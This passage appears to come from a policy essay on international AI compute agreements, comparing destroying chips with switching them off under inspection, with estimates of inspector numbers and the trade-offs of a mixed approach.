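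The disadvantage of switching chips off is that inspectors have to keep watching them, whereas they could leave once the chips were destroyed. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, 200 data centres would need 400 inspectors. A government that expelled the inspectors could restart the chips within days, unless another country held some essential parts.

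The parties could also destroy some chips and switch off others. A state with a million chips might destroy 500,000, switch off 400,000 and keep 100,000 running. If the agreement failed, it could quickly return to half of its original computing power, compared with a tenth if it had destroyed 900,000. If monitoring improved, the 400,000 idle chips could be put to civilian use. If inspectors later found that the state had hidden 50,000 chips, its rival could restart some of the chips it had switched off, which it couldn't do if it had destroyed them.
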